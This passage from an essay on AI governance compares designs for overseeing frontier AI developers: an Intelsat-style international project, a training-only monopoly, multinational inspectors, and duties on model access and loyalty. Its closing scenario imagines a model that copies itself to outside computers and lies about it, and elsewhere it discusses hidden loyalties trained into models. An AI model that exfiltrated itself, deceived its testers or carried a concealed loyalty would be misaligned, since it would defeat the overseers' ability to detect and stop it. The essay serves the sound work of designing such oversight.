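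Trawick and his colleagues found that the court's judges rarely hear formal complaints, because the farmers seldom come into conflict. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) compared the standard account with research on the region's canals from the thirteenth to the eighteenth century. He confirmed the value of local autonomy but questioned whether the communities had always been democratic, or as stable as scholars had claimed. Valencia is good evidence that nested authorities can last, but weaker evidence that they stay accountable to everyone they govern.

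The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* (2026) applied nesting to AI. The institute, which trains and funds technologists, would leave most questions about the use of AI to the professions that understand the work. Cancer doctors learn how well a model performs by using it, and a central regulator cannot know this beforehand. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge them more, and a purchasing officer could refuse to buy the tools. Governments would handle the few matters that no profession can, such as the security of model weights.

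A reader of the essay objected that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe when they mean that it will take their jobs. Valencia's farmers have less reason to abuse their authority, because everyone who governs the water also needs it.

The essay concedes that no quantity of nested bodies "can resolve the production-side concentration of frontier AI". A hospital that rejects one company's model can buy another's, but if a single project made every model, the hospital would have to accept its terms or work without AI. Nested bodies also have no say over a model that a developer trains and uses only internally. Nested tiers can govern the use of AI well, but someone still has to design the top tier.

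### An international project modeled on Intelsat

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes such a tier in unusual detail. He modeled it on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

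Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes an international project with a limited monopoly on training large AI models. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ operations outside the project if the project approved and its overseers could verify that the model would not do much to automate AI research. Companies could then keep building large models for other purposes. The aim is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill was unsure whether this is technically possible. It may be hard to keep a model that writes excellent software from helping with AI research.

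The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that respect the limits on training, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could buy shares but not vote. The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or changing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block such a decision.

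MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the condition about founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the rules counted only governments' shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision by itself. The allies' veto is therefore secure only if the treaty includes the condition about founders.

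The allies could also physically stop the project. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches to shut down its data centers. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six of the nine founders had to agree to unlock them. This protects stored weights better than weights in use, because chips need a readable copy to run the model, and whoever controls the building may be able to take it. The kill switches are a stronger check, but any of the nine governments could use them in an unrelated dispute. MacAskill thought the United States might refuse them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests in a footnote that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, which would leave the American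 half running.

Governments with more than 1 percent of the investment would appoint the board, which would both run the project and enforce the treaty. The draft creates no separate court or inspectorate, so board members would oversee a project that their own countries profit from, a conflict of interest similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's.

### What happened to the original Intelsat

Hadshar and MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the United States could have built a satellite network alone but chose a shared one to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. Under interim agreements signed in 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5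 percent of the votes, which meant winning at least some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

The Americans got quick agreement on these terms by promising to renegotiate them. The renegotiation produced the permanent agreements of 1973, which capped American votes at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade before competitors weakened it. Its members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

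A dominant member can therefore give up control on schedule. But the United States had less to lose than the leader in AI might. All the negotiators expected its technical lead to shrink, other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and competitors could eventually launch their own satellites. Hadshar and MacAskill noted that the United States might be less willing to give up future influence over AI if its lead were growing.

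MacAskill's project would also begin under interim rules, which members would have to replace within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Hadshar and MacAskill supported interim rules in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) because, if AI progress became explosive, the first project to reach AGI might become a world government in practice, and nobody should fix the constitution of a world government in a hurry. But a project that powerful could ignore the deadline. A first renegotiation before AGI, while the project still needed its partners' chips and money, would be more credible.

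MacAskill still tentatively favored an international project over the alternatives he considered feasible, but he had become more hesitant. He now thought an intelligence explosion might be milder than he had expected and that ordinary commercial incentives might solve the alignment problem. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly.

### One project for the costliest training only

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of data, from which it learns general patterns, and then post-train it to follow instructions, use tools or do a particular job. A government could give one national project a monopoly on pre-training frontier models and let more than five companies adapt and sell those models. The project would test each model for catastrophic risks before passing it to the companies, and the law would forbid the project to do almost anything else.

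The project then could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. Domestic developers would no longer race to pre-train the next model, but they would still race to sell products, and the country would still have foreign rivals. Customers could still switch between companies.

The law would need an exception, however, because the project would have to do some post-training itself to test its models and improve its methods. This would include training AI agents to do research. The project would then have the country's best research agents before anyone else, which is one of the advantages that critics of a single project fear most.

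The companies would have the skill to find faults in the project's models and a strong motive to look, because those faults would harm their own customers. But a company that embarrassed the project might lose access to the next model unless the law guaranteed equal treatment. If the project handed over the weights, thieves would have more than five additional places to steal them. If it kept the weights and let companies adapt models remotely, it could cut off any company. A hidden loyalty in the original model might also remain in every company's product.

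A company might also do so much post-training that it in effect built a new frontier model. The law would therefore have to cap post-training compute, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

A ban on entering other businesses can last. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications, and the limit held until a new settlement led to the company's breakup in the 1980s. The companies that sold the AI project's models would lobby to keep the ban, since they would suffer first if the project competed with them. But AT&T was a private company under a court order. A government that owned the AI project would appoint its director and probably its inspectors, and only the legislature and the courts could make that government obey the ban.

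### Several developers with overseers from different governments

A treaty could leave several developers in place, set one minimum standard for all of them and let more than one government enforce it. For example, American, European and Japanese inspectors could each examine any frontier developer in the member countries and order a halt, even if the other two had no objection. Each government would appoint its own inspectors and could not dismiss another's, and a tribunal would hear appeals. A majority of governments could update the standard.

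Parts of this design already exist. The European Union can restrict sales in its own market and the UK's AI Security Institute can test models that developers provide, but neither can stop a training run in California. The shared rules would also reduce racing by binding every developer at once, even if some were more advanced than others.

The main danger is that a government might halt a foreign company to help its own. Valencia's court guards against bias in favor of the accused by making the accused's own syndic step aside. Its judges also have a reason to treat farmers from other canals fairly, because one of their own farmers may be accused next. A government with no frontier developer lacks this incentive, because it has no developer that could be halted in turn.

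One remedy is to let any inspectorate order a short halt but require a second inspectorate to confirm a lasting one. If three independent inspectorates each object to 10 percent of safe models and miss 20 percent of dangerous ones, requiring one objection stops 27 percent of safe models and lets 0.8 percent of dangerous ones through. Requiring two stops only 2.8 percent of safe models but lets 10.4 percent of dangerous ones through. The confirmation rule is reasonable for steps that a developer can reverse. The release of model weights cannot be reversed, so one objection should be enough to block it until the tribunal overrules that objection.

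Withdrawing from such a treaty would be easier than abolishing all its parts. The American president might expel the foreign inspectors, but could not repeal the European and Japanese laws that support their work. Those laws could specify in advance that if a host country expels inspectors, Europe and Japan will stop selling it chipmaking equipment and close their markets to its AI models.

### Duties on access and loyalty

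Cotra proposed two duties a country could impose without a treaty or a merger. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently.

The duty to sell would stop a company from keeping its best AI to itself, but some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone. In April 2026, the duty would have forced Anthropic either to offer Claude Mythos Preview to any buyer, including criminals, or to stop using it. If companies could exempt dangerous models themselves, they could keep the models that gave them the most power, so an outside body would have to grant the exemptions. It could perhaps require that independent evaluators and competing safety researchers get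 access instead. The law would also have to regulate prices, since a company could otherwise comply by offering a model at a price almost no one could pay.

The duty to obey the law has a similar gap. It protects the public against a chief executive who wants a private army of AI workers, but it protects them less against a ruler who can change the law or has loyal judges to interpret it. MacAskill's draft treaty usefully adds a rule that no model may be loyal to a single country or person.

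Cotra acknowledged that both duties would require a third party to verify compliance, but she did not say who would appoint it. If a single federal agency verified compliance, the country would have several developers but only one overseer. Nobody yet has a reliable test for a hidden loyalty.

### How the designs meet the conditions of polycentricity

The table applies the three conditions to authority over frontier training and its risks.

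| Design | Many decision centers? | Limited and autonomous powers? | Shared rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested tiers | Over use, yes; over training, only if the top tier has several | Yes for professional bodies, which have no power over training | Yes, if the top tier sets them |
| Intelsat-style project | Nine founders on major decisions; one on the rest | Partly, through kill switches and divided weights | Yes, but the board enforces them on itself |
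| Training-only project | No; many companies, but only over products | Weak, since companies depend on the project for models | Yes, by national law |
| Divided overseers | Yes | Yes, if expelling inspectors carries a heavy cost | Yes, with a tribunal |
| Duties on access and loyalty | Several developers, but perhaps one overseer | Depends on who appoints the verifier | Yes, by national law |

Only the design with divided overseers clearly meets all three conditions, and it also requires the leading country to give up the most.

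### An order to hide a dangerous result

Suppose a safety test shows that a new model copied itself to outside computers and lied about it. The head of the leading country's government wants the model in use before a rival country catches up, and orders the developer to classify the result and carry on.

The staff who ran the test would know first in every design. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommended that a project have its own auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for handling unacceptable risks and internal power grabs. Such a team would make it harder for the director to claim ignorance, but it could not overrule the head of government, so the outcome would depend on who else found out.

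Under nested tiers, hospitals and insurers would learn nothing until a finished product caused problems. The government that ordered the training would also be the top tier. A whistleblower could go to a court or the legislature, but no professional body could stop the training.

In the Intelsat-style project, the draft's list of major decisions does not include hiding a test result, so the United States could order it with its own votes. Foreign staff might warn their governments. Any founder that learned of the hidden result could shut down the data centers, and four founders could refuse to deploy the model. If none of them learned of it, they might vote for deployment in good faith. The 1964 agreements gave every member of Intelsat free access to technical data. A similar right to all safety results would make them much harder to hide.

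The training-only project would have to pass the model to the companies before the public could use it. With more than five teams examining it, at least one would probably notice the same behavior and could refuse to sell the model. But the companies could not stop the project from using the model for its own research, and they would find nothing if the project never released it to them.

Under Cotra's duties, a company that used the model internally would have to sell it, so rivals and independent laboratories could repeat the test. They could publish the result, but halting the company would take a court or an overseer with the power to do so. The model might refuse to help with an illegal cover-up, but if the secrecy order were lawful, a model trained to obey the law would help carry it out. To prevent this, the law would have to bar all officials from classifying such a result.

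With divided overseers, the American inspectors might obey the president, but the European and Japanese inspectors would have run their own tests. Either the Europeans or the Japanese could order a halt and inform the tribunal. The president could expel them, but that would warn the other members that something was wrong, and their governments could then cut off equipment and markets. If the developer needed only a few more weeks, those measures would come too late, and stopping it would be up to its own staff and its country's courts and legislators.
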